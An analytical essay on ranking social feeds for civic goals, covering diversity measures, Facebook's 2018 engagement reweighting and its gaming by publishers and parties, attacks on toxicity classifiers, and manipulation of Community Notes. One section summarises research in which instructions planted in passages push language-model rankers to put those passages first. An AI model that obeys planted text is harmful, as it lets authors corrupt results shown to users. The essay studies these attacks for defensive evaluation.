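Source entropy gives the highest score to the one-sided feed in the first row and the lowest to the balanced newspaper. The other two measures correct this, but no measure in the table distinguishes the last two rows. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports another objection, that measures of this kind equate political disagreement with a difference in viewpoint. Two residents may both oppose the closure, one because of the children and the other because of the building's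 history.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving diversity metrics for news recommenders from democratic theory. A platform would then have to say why it wants diversity before choosing how to measure it.

What a feed shows also differs from what people read. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, the entropy of publishers (a measure of their variety) was about 31% lower among the articles people clicked than among those the system had recommended. Some of that drop occurs because people click on far fewer articles than they see, and a smaller sample has a lower maximum entropy (four articles can't exceed 2 bits). After matching the number of articles in each group, the audit treats the concentration of clicks on certain publishers as its more reliable finding. A ranker that recommended a wider range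 of publishers could still leave people reading the same few.

### Experiments on diverse exposure

The largest experiment on the cross-cutting share took place on Facebook during the 2020 election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what American adults were seeing. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The rest came from sources that were neither.

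These labels apply to sources rather than individual posts. A Facebook model scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and a page's position was the average score of its audience. Pages at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A gardening page with mostly conservative followers was therefore cross-cutting for a liberal user, even if it never posted about politics. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political.

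In a three-month experiment with 23,377 consenting users, Facebook demoted posts from like-minded sources in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Those sources supplied 36.2% of the content this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The group also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. Although several scores that a platform might call prosocial improved, none of the eight measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

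One reason may be that the demoted posts were mostly replaced by posts from sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting, so cross-cutting exposure rose only modestly. Participants also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw.

Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that its rankers succeeded where the Facebook experiments failed because they showed people more bridging posts from the other side, not just more posts from it. That may be right, but the results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but their Facebook experiment could easily have missed effects as small as the Challenge's, which averaged 0.027 and reached 0.044 at most.

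Other experiments have both increased and reduced polarization. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a 2018 study in which conservatives' views became more extreme after a bot reshared posts from the other side. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment that asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with, which shrank the gap between the parties by about 1 degree. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) shows how both could happen. In its simulations, more diverse exposure brings a population together if people tend to move toward the views they meet, but exposure to the other side can drive it apart if people recoil. The model's parameters aren't fitted to data, so it can't be used to determine which is more common.

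The reason a person sees opposing posts probably matters too. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a study showing that X's ranker favours posts that go against a user's values. The researchers suggest that users reply to such posts to argue, and that the ranker treats the replies as interest. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), adds that the study collected the feeds and values of 715 American users. It also reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X has since cut recommendations of such rage bait by a factor of ten.

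A conflict of values is not quite the same as a conflict of parties, but a feed that provokes users with content that goes against their values would probably still have a high cross-cutting share. A platform could present that as a success for diversity. The last row of the library table shows such a feed.

Two of the Challenge's rankers tested more deliberate kinds of diversity. *Add News* drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It then picked the posts closest in topic to what each user had been seeing. The designers did not try to preserve the political balance at that stage, so an individual user may not have seen a diverse mix. The fall in polarization is therefore evidence for adding reliable news, but only indirect evidence for balance.

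*Diverse Approval* inserted at most one post per source in each batch, so its additions had the highest possible source entropy. It had the smallest effect on polarization of the five. This is weak evidence against ranking by agreement between opposed groups, because the ranker relied on a language model's unchecked estimates of approval. The designers also changed the ranker several times during the experiment, for example by widening the political range of its news sources ten days before the election.

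### What nobody could game

In the Challenge and the other two field experiments, authors did not know that the ranking had changed, so none of the three results is direct evidence about gaming. Even the Facebook experiment involved only about one in ten thousand of the site's monthly American users, too few for an author to notice or write for.

Supporters of prosocial ranking take this to mean that the measured effects are underestimates, since they expect people who post to become more constructive in response. Stray and colleagues also cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material, so the effects of a platform-wide change would compound. On this view, 0.027 standard deviations is only the initial effect.

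Sceptics argue that the effect of 0.027 may be closer to an upper limit, because a proxy works best while nobody is trying to raise it. Once authors add respectful phrases to reach an audience, readers may benefit less from a feed with the same high scores.

The existing experiments can't settle this dispute, but the rankers differ in how easily an author could exploit them. The Jigsaw formulas respond to wording, so an author can raise a score with a sentence or two. The ranker on X demoted posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile attitudes, so an author who knew the rule could express three without being demoted. *Add News* is harder to enter by rewording, because outlets had to be on lists of sources that two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider highly reliable. A listed outlet could still cover popular topics to reach more feeds.

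The Challenge collected 1.2 million posts and comments by its participants, which the team has not yet analysed, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge. These texts could show whether people who see more constructive posts write more constructively themselves. That would test part of the supporters' argument, but not whether people would game the scores, since the participants' own posts earned no reward.

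MySky comes closer to a real test because Tech and Social Cohesion have published the qualities that raise and lower the score, so writers can know what its feed rewards. But its 60,000 users may be too small an audience for many people to write for.

Detecting a partial loss of effect would take a much larger experiment. Suppose gaming halved the effect of *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, to 0.021 standard deviations. The Challenge measured that ranker's effect with a standard error of 0.017, so a repeat of the same size would probably find no significant effect and could not show whether the score had lost half its effect or all of it.

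## How publishers and politicians adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking change

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), by which it meant comments, reactions and reshares between people. Unlike the people whose posts were ranked in the field experiments, publishers and political parties knew about the change, and they had strong reason to work out what it rewarded. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to American regulators and that journalists described in 2021.

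### What Facebook counted as meaningful

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, wrote that the company would "prioritize posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. He said publishers and businesses would reach fewer people, and those whose posts drew few comments could lose the most. This was a fairly clear hint to write posts that people would comment on. Mosseri also expected some gaming, since he said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

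Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents. In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it.

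Staff put the first version together in little more than a month, Metz reported for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021). They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which is a measure of engagement.

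| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 in Metz's account, up to 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (at least five different words, or for messages and reshares a photo or video) | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The number was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

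The formula scores comments the same way whether people are having a conversation or a fight. Suppose two local pages post about the library closure. An explanation of the budget gets 100 likes and four long comments, for a score of 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 points. An insult to the councillors gets 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 25 long comments, for a score of 20 + 30 × 5 + 25 × 30 = 920. Even if everyone reacting to the insult were a stranger and the multiplier cut its score to 276, it would still beat the explanation's full 220.

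The weights also matched the survey poorly. Respondents said who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Yet a reshare with a short sentence added could earn 30 points, while a long comment from a stranger earned 9.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the new ranking. He cited a BuzzFeed list headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti wrote that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives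 meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a business interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher looked into the problem that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative. Data on 13 other popular publishers and sites suggested that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that the ranking change was the cause, because a controversial story can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

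Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the ranking change. Spanish parties said they used harsh attacks on opponents because they worked, though they tried to avoid them. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

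This testimony has obvious weaknesses, since blaming Facebook gives a party an excuse for its attacks and the 80% is one team's estimate of its own output. But these teams were admitting to something unflattering, and they were in a good position to know why they had changed their posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. This is weaker evidence, because the figure covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017 and the rise may have had little to do with ranking.

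When every party becomes more negative, the order of posts may stay the same, as it does in the model of two competing producers. But if the parties were right, readers were still worse off because their feeds filled with attacks, a harm the model leaves out.

Facebook's own staff found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But they also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

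The clearest case of gaming involved very short comments. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, until 2020, a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes. People often used such comments to push posts up the feed, though they added nothing to the conversation.

### Corrections from 2018 to 2025

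Facebook changed the weights repeatedly. The table draws on Merrill and Oremus for the emoji and video weights, Hagey and Horwitz for the correction for civic and health posts, and Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, for the later history of news on the platform.

| Date | Facebook's change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
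| 2018 | Lower weight for emoji reactions, from 5 likes to 4 | None given |
| April 2019 | Demotion of posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Unclear from the documents |
| Spring 2020 | Less weight, for civic and health posts, on comments and shares expected further down a chain of reshares | Less false content in early tests |
| 2020 | Lower weight for all emoji reactions, to 1.5 likes | None given |
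| September 2020 | Weight of 0 for "angry" and 2 for "love" and "sad"; no points for one-character comments | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence; no change in users' activity |
| January 2021 | Cap of 60 on the weight of live video, previously as high as 600 | None given |
| February 2021 to July 2022 | Tests, then global use, of a lower ranking for political content | Fewer reactions to news |
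| April 2023 | No runs of several political posts in one feed | A further fall |
| January 2025 | End of the demotion of news and civic content | More reactions to news |

Facebook set the emoji weights in 2017, before the MSI announcement, and applied them to every reaction. The Cato Institute objected that the *Post*'s headline singled out anger, although people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. According to a 2020 document, people used "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, the love reactions would be worth 55 billion points and the angry ones about 2 billion.

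This shows that anger contributed little to the total, but its weight could still have done harm. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality civic news. Extra weight for angry reactions therefore disproportionately boosted the posts the company was trying to limit. Setting the weight to zero reduced users' exposure to misinformation without reducing their activity, although Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time. For over a year before that, staff had been circulating proposals to cut the weight.

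Very high scores also made some of the company's safeguards ineffective. When Facebook's systems classified a post as bad, they could halve its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Even after halving, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of a feed. A prosocial score between 0 and 1 avoids this problem, provided that the engagement total it is weighed against also has a limit.

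In 2021 Facebook began to place less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, abandoning much of the MSI approach in politics. Talaga and colleagues followed 40 American news organizations and report that reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. That figure compares an average of about 2,400 reactions per post between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included a presidential election, with about 520 at the lowest point. Measured from the two quieter years before April 2020, when posts averaged about 1,550 reactions, the fall is two-thirds. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as restaurant chains and sports leagues, rose over the same period.

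Facebook announced the end of this policy on 7 January 2025. Reactions to news nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, and only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The best estimate for the start of the rise is 9 December 2024, a month before the announcement and a month after Donald Trump's election, so the timing is not conclusive. Talaga and colleagues say they can't rule out political events as the cause. Their data end on 13 February 2025, too early to show whether the lower-quality outlets kept their advantage through the rest of 2025 and 2026.

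### New posts or wider reach for old ones

A feed can become angrier because authors write more angry posts or because the ranker shows existing ones to more people. These effects are hard to separate because the share of the rise attributed to each can depend on which change came first, as an example based on the Polish party's estimate shows. Suppose half the party's posts are negative and the ranker starts to give each negative post twice as many views as a positive one. Negative posts then rise from 50% to 67% of what readers see from the party, though the party has changed nothing. If the party then makes 80% of its posts negative, their share reaches 89%. In this order, the party's change adds 22 points of the 39-point rise. If the party had changed first, it would have added 30 points and the ranker 9.

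Some evidence suggests that the ranker itself increased engagement with Republican posts. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local parties. Near the end of 2018, Republican pages began to get many more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones. In the first half of 2019, people shared Republican posts about twice as often as Democratic ones, even though Democratic parties posted more. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* adds that nothing similar happened on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm less likely. The study counted only posts and reactions, so it can't rule out that Republican parties also changed their tone. Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause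 without seeing the algorithm.

*Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) examined how shares turned into views for 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022. According to conference notes on snurb.info, which appear to describe the same analysis, links shared by strongly partisan audiences lost views after Facebook penalised such links in the third quarter of 2020, while quality news gained views. The old pattern returned when Facebook rolled back the penalty. Clicks per share stayed broadly flat throughout, which suggests that the ranking changed more than readers' interest did.

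The best evidence on what authors write comes from July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in feeds. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines for the same articles. He measured slant by whether the phrases in a headline were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and used this equation:

|post slant − print slant| = outlet effect + date effect + b₀ · |print slant| + b₁ · after · |print slant|

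The variable "after" is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it. Shen measures how political an article was by the size of its print headline's slant, since the announcement should matter more for political stories. In the three weeks before and after the announcement, b₀ was 0.714 and b₁ was −0.304. This means each extra point of print slant went with 0.71 points of extra difference between the post and the print headline before the announcement, and 0.41 points after it.

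Views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000 in the same period, but the proportion of viewers who engaged did not change. The newspapers were therefore probably responding to the ranking rather than a change in readers' tastes. When Shen repeated the test on dates without an announcement, he found no significant effects.

Another of Shen's regressions predicts the slant of the post directly from that of the print headline, and its coefficient rose from 0.34 to 0.63. Posts about articles with slanted print headlines became more slanted relative to other posts. The newspapers apparently stopped rewriting political headlines for Facebook, so the posts kept whatever slant the print editors had chosen and did not necessarily become more moderate.

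The measure of slant is also crude. A *New York Times* post headed "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scores −7.17, well to the left, while the print version, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scores 0. Few readers would notice any difference in partisanship. Shen also found no change in emotional tone, which is what the Polish and Spanish parties talked about.

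He also estimates that removing the ranker's preference for slanted content would eliminate about 90% of the slant that outlets add online. The estimate comes from a model that assumes outlets add slant only to win recommendations, so much of the result is assumed rather than measured.

Publishers can also respond by changing how much they post. Neither Shen nor Talaga and colleagues found that news outlets posted less as Facebook demoted political content. But Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, report that the political share of posts rose sharply after the 2018 change because the number of non-political posts shrank. They interpret this as reduced visibility, but their data are posts published by pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, not the feeds those people saw. Some pages about recipes or hobbies may plausibly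 have posted less once fewer people saw their posts, which could make a feed more political even if nobody posted more about politics.

It is unclear whether negativity increased engagement. Two studies of American politics on Facebook reach different conclusions. Macdonald, Russell and Hua found that negative posts by candidates for the House of Representatives drew more engagement. Kim's *Negativity vs. Incivility* (2026), which covered 1,493 partisan pages over 13 years, found that negative posts got more angry reactions but fewer likes and shares. Kim also found that uncivil posts got more engagement of several kinds, and that this link remained fairly stable over time. For news, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negativity reduced reactions and comments across six countries and had no effect on sharing.

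The Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents worked best, which fits Kim's result for incivility. A party that posted gloomier news about the economy might have gained nothing. Authors often have to guess what a ranker rewards, so some may have become more negative without benefiting from it.

Both mechanisms were probably at work, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have measured large changes in reach after Facebook altered its ranking. The best measurement of changes in what authors wrote concerns the slant of newspaper headlines in 2022, and the evidence that parties became more negative in 2018 still comes mostly from the parties' own statements.

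### An engagement measure with a civic name

Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the company had a team working to limit this.

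Stone's point is fair about national polarization, but the parties were complaining about their own posts. Backstrom concedes in his answer that gaming occurred. Zuckerberg also limited what Backstrom's team could do by resisting some of its proposals. In April 2020 the team suggested extending the correction for civic and health posts to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then Facebook was protecting MSI itself, which it had introduced as a stand-in for valuable contact between people.

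The spokeswoman's defence also supports a different criticism, that MSI was never a prosocial score. It reweighted engagement signals that Facebook already used. Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) described the change as a move from time spent to engagement as the measure of success. Staff continued to judge MSI by commercial results. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that it no longer helped increase visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

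Facebook surveyed users about meaning and gave less credit for interactions between strangers, and Zuckerberg announced in advance that time spent would fall. Critics therefore overstate their case if they mean that the name "meaningful social interactions" was only a cover. But the survey questions covered types of feedback, not what posts or comments said, as Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz. A formula built from the answers could not penalise a pile-on.

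Supporters of civility classifiers and diverse approval can therefore argue that the failure of MSI is little evidence against their own scores, since the BuzzFeed post about white people would probably have scored poorly on both. This is a reasonable response to the findings on anger, but a weaker one to the findings on authors. Within about a year, and without seeing the weights, authors worked out what the ranker rewarded, and they produced it even when they disliked doing so. Parties with professional social media teams would presumably study a civility score just as closely.

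### When Facebook rewarded quality

An earlier Facebook change had more encouraging results. In December 2013 and August 2014, the company changed its ranking to show users more quality news and fewer uninformative posts. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) used German newspapers' print editions to estimate what the newspapers would have posted without the change. The newspapers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues. The increase was politically balanced, apart from a larger rise in coverage of the Left Party, which had previously received little. Each newspaper's posts also included a wider range of political viewpoints.

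This is better causal evidence than the parties' testimony, because the print editions reflect the same political events and editors but not Facebook's rewards. It supports the hope that authors will supply more worthwhile content when a platform rewards it. The change may have taken newspapers little effort, though, since they could post reports they were already printing. The study measured the number and diversity of posts, so it can't show whether the reporting improved.

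Newspapers also had little need to fake political news because they produce it every day, whereas a restaurant or a meme page would have had to imitate it to get the same reward. The result is therefore most relevant to scores that established producers can raise by selecting different pieces from the work they already do, as with the reliable outlets in *Add News*.

None of these field studies tested a score for a text's civility or for agreement between opposed groups. *CHASE* (2026), a simulation, comes closer to showing what happens when authors can keep rewriting a text to suit a fixed judge. Its simulated creators revised documents for 20 rounds in response to a language model's rankings. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranking favoured became less closely aligned with independently judged quality, even though the ranker never changed. The size and form of the changes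 varied considerably by subject. Control runs with arbitrary rewriting indicated that the pursuit of a higher rank had caused the shift, not repeated editing alone. Real authors might hold back sooner because, unlike the simulated creators, they have reputations to protect and readers to lose.

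## Whether scores can be faked by hostile users

A newspaper or party that games a score risks losing readers. That risk doesn't deter a harasser with a throwaway account, and it may not deter a group that wants to bury an accurate correction. Such users can influence a text score only through the wording of their own posts, but they can influence an agreement score by rating other people's posts. Researchers have tested both kinds of score against attack, though mostly on old datasets or in simulations and never on a live feed.

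### Disguised insults

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini et al., 2017), published the year the tool was released, showed that altering the spelling of an insult could lower its toxicity score. Negating an insult, however, left the score high. That error doesn't help hostile users, but it suggested that the model responded more to particular words than to the meaning of a sentence. Websites could also show commenters their score as they typed, which might persuade some people to calm down but would let others reword an insult until it scored low.

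Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested several kinds of edit on a range of hate-speech detectors. Adding unrelated positive words to a message lowered its scores most, and the choice of detector made little difference.

Jigsaw replaced Perspective's model in 2022, but Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) report in *Not-in-Perspective* that Perspective still gave high toxicity scores to negated insults, though it is not clear which version they tested. Their remedy finds the phrases that a negation applies to and reverses the toxicity score of each one. This improved accuracy on a test set of 800 altered comments, but it corrects only one kind of error, and they argue that each kind of attack needs its own defence.

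Classifiers also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Optimus* (2025) reports average F1 scores of 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation tool on its datasets. F1 combines the share of toxic texts a tool finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A harasser who keeps trying could therefore get some insults past either tool without any special technique.

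The most detailed recent test is in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025). They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxicity, each once on human-written comments and once on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. An automated attack then replaced words to change each classifier's output while largely preserving the meaning. It succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the model and dataset, and on 80.5% for Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier from Meta.

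These figures overstate how easily people could hide insults. Only 583 of the 7,400 human comments in the test set were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 88% of those successes made a harmless comment look toxic. The paper's claim that attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero counts only the texts on which the attack worked. The ToxiGen results are more relevant to evasion because about half of those test statements were toxic.

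The attack also had full access to each model's inner workings, which a platform would not normally give its users. Texts tailored to the small classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2 in at most 15% of cases overall, but in 31% to 42% of cases for toxic ToxiGen statements. An attacker without that access would probably succeed less often than the headline figures suggest, but still often enough to matter.

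Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared several defences. One switches off the parts of the network that the attack exploits most, and others retrain the classifier on altered texts. At their best, these defences restored accuracy on the attacked texts to between 29% and 73%. Training on altered examples worked best for ToxiGen and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary text there, but for the human comments it reduced that accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Protection also varied by the group targeted. On ToxiGen, switching off two parts of the network recovered 9.8 points of accuracy for statements about Chinese people and up to 43.2 for statements about Native Americans.

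The attacked texts had been tailored to the original classifiers. An attacker who knew about a defence could tailor new texts to the defended classifiers, so a platform should expect less protection than these figures indicate.

### Hostile meaning in courteous words

A human rater would still mark a misspelt insult as an insult, so a better classifier can catch it. Courteous hostility is harder to deal with because it may satisfy the written definition of civility.

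Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Suppose a resident writes, in measured language, that families who moved to the town recently should have no say over its library. The comment isn't rude, but some raters might call it disrespectful or unreasonable, particularly if they had recently moved there themselves. If three out of ten did, a classifier that perfectly predicted the share of raters who object would give it about 0.3. *Optimus* counted a comment as toxic only at 0.5 or above, so this one would pass even if the classifier made no error.

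*Critical Perspectives* (2023), a set of test cases for Perspective, similarly suggests that the tool relies too much on a conventional idea of toxicity and may miss harmful text "on the margins". That reliance is only a suspected cause, but it is consistent with how the labels are made.

A broader definition of hostility can help. ToxiGen includes subtle hostility toward minorities, and the classifiers that Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained on it were right about 82% to 86% of the time on a balanced test. Models can evidently learn to recognise some hostility without crude words if the labels include it.

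A classifier can also miss toxic comments that nobody has disguised. Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the toxic human comments because its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness.

Broadening the definition also makes it more contentious. People with different politics can often agree that a comment is rude, but they are less likely to agree on whether a calm argument about immigration or religion is hostile. A platform that penalises such arguments has to take a position on them. Better models alone cannot remove this weakness in text scores.

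### Text that addresses the ranker

Replacing a classifier with a language model adds another weakness. The model receives both its instructions and the post as text, so an author can include wording meant to influence the score, a technique known as prompt injection.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested whether text planted in search results can manipulate their ranking. They asked language models to choose or order passages by relevance, planted instructions in a passage the model had not chosen, and asked again. With the larger models, the planted instructions moved their passage to first place more than 90% of the time in most settings. For GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was close to 100% when the model compared only two passages.

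Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions wherever they appear. The smallest Qwen3 model was an exception, being more vulnerable than some larger ones. The smallest Gemma 3 model resisted attacks well but ranked passages worse than a plain keyword search.

In another test, Yin and colleagues planted text in every irrelevant passage among the top 100 candidates for a search. They scored the quality of the first ten results on a scale where 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, below the 0.51 that the keyword search achieved without a language model. This is close to a worst case, since a real feed would rarely contain so many hostile posts.

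Planted text changed the choices of two models from Google's older Flan-T5 family only about 3% of the time and did not reduce the quality of their results. They scored 0.66 and 0.69 without an attack, so a platform would give up only a little accuracy by using them. They read the whole input before answering, which Yin and colleagues think may help. However, the models couldn't produce a usable ordering when asked to rank a whole list at once.

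Tests on product listings found smaller and less consistent effects. Researchers added text that was meant to read naturally while moving a chosen product up the list. In *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the product's average position was 1.5 to 2.5 in lists of eight or ten. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on the same four small models, using one of the same datasets, and found average positions of 4.3 to 7.3, when chance would give about 5.5. Its own method did better, at 2.4 to 5.3.

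Researchers who introduce a new method have an incentive to show older ones doing badly, so the truth may lie between these results. But the results differ so much that neither paper's figures can reliably predict how well a subtle attack would work elsewhere.

None of these experiments used a social media feed, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The feeds described so far also use language models differently. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each post separately, whereas Yin and colleagues chose to test only models that compare passages. A post that is rated separately can't directly displace the posts around it, but its author still controls most of what the model reads. Short texts were also easier to attack than long ones, perhaps because the planted wording makes up more of the text, and most posts are short. A platform that scores posts with a language model should therefore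 assume that users can fake the scores until its own tests show otherwise.

### Manufacturing agreement

An attacker gains little by wording a proposed community note politely or cleverly if people on both sides still have to approve it. The attacker has to supply the approval instead.

Hostile users could in principle fake scores because the rater factor is computed only from past ratings, which show how an account has behaved and not necessarily what its owner believes. If one group controls several accounts and has them rate like people with opposing views, the system places those accounts on opposite sides. When they all support the same note, the system treats their support as agreement across the divide. The calculation works as designed, but the ratings alone don't show whether an account's history was staged.

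Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts using X's public data from January 2025 and found that the accounts could reach positions from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters. They then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift recent notes over the publication threshold of 0.40.

| Note's original intercept | Lifted with fewer than ten ratings, using positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Lifted with fewer than ten ratings, using positions from −1 to 1 |
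|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| Below 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% is a better estimate of what the simulated accounts could do, because they never reached the ends of the wider range that real raters occupy. Notes that had already received clear disapproval were safe from an attack of this size. Most of the vulnerable notes were close to the threshold.

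A note with a low intercept can still be true. Some of the notes that a few accounts could lift probably simply had too few ratings and deserved publication anyway. The simulation shows that a small group can fake consensus, but not how often this would put misleading notes in front of readers.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. This happens because of how the model fits a line to the ratings. Suppose five raters of a library note have a factor of −0.4, five have −0.6, and three in each group find the note helpful. The line is flat at 0.6. Subtracting the earlier example's baseline of 0.3 leaves an intercept of 0.3, and the note fails.

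A more extreme rater on the same side, with a factor of −1, then marks the note "not helpful". The line now slopes upward from left to right, and with no ratings from the other side to lower it, it reaches 1.0 at a factor of zero. The negative rating has raised the intercept to 0.7. In effect, the model predicts that people on the other side would like the note, though none of them has rated it.

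Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that this property is undesirable, but it is probably not very useful to an attacker. The slope in the example gives a note factor of 0.83, well over the limit of 0.5, so X would still not publish the note. The effect also requires existing raters to be bunched on one side, and regularization, which the example ignores, would weaken it.

### Blocking a note

Hostile users may find it more useful to stop a note than to publish one. A politician's supporters, for example, might want to keep an accurate correction off a misleading post.

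Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on synthetic ratings to test whether hostile users could fake scores. Their main simulation had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Because they set each note's true helpfulness themselves, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

When about 20% of raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes from one side, they suppressed all of those notes, while helpful notes from the other side were unaffected. When hostile raters marked down every helpful note instead, they didn't need to coordinate, and about 12% of all raters were enough to make the algorithm publish only unhelpful notes.

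The breakdown is abrupt because of a filter meant to prevent it. The algorithm drops raters whose ratings match its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This works while hostile raters are few. Once they reach about 12%, they begin to change the decisions, so their ratings match and the filter keeps them.

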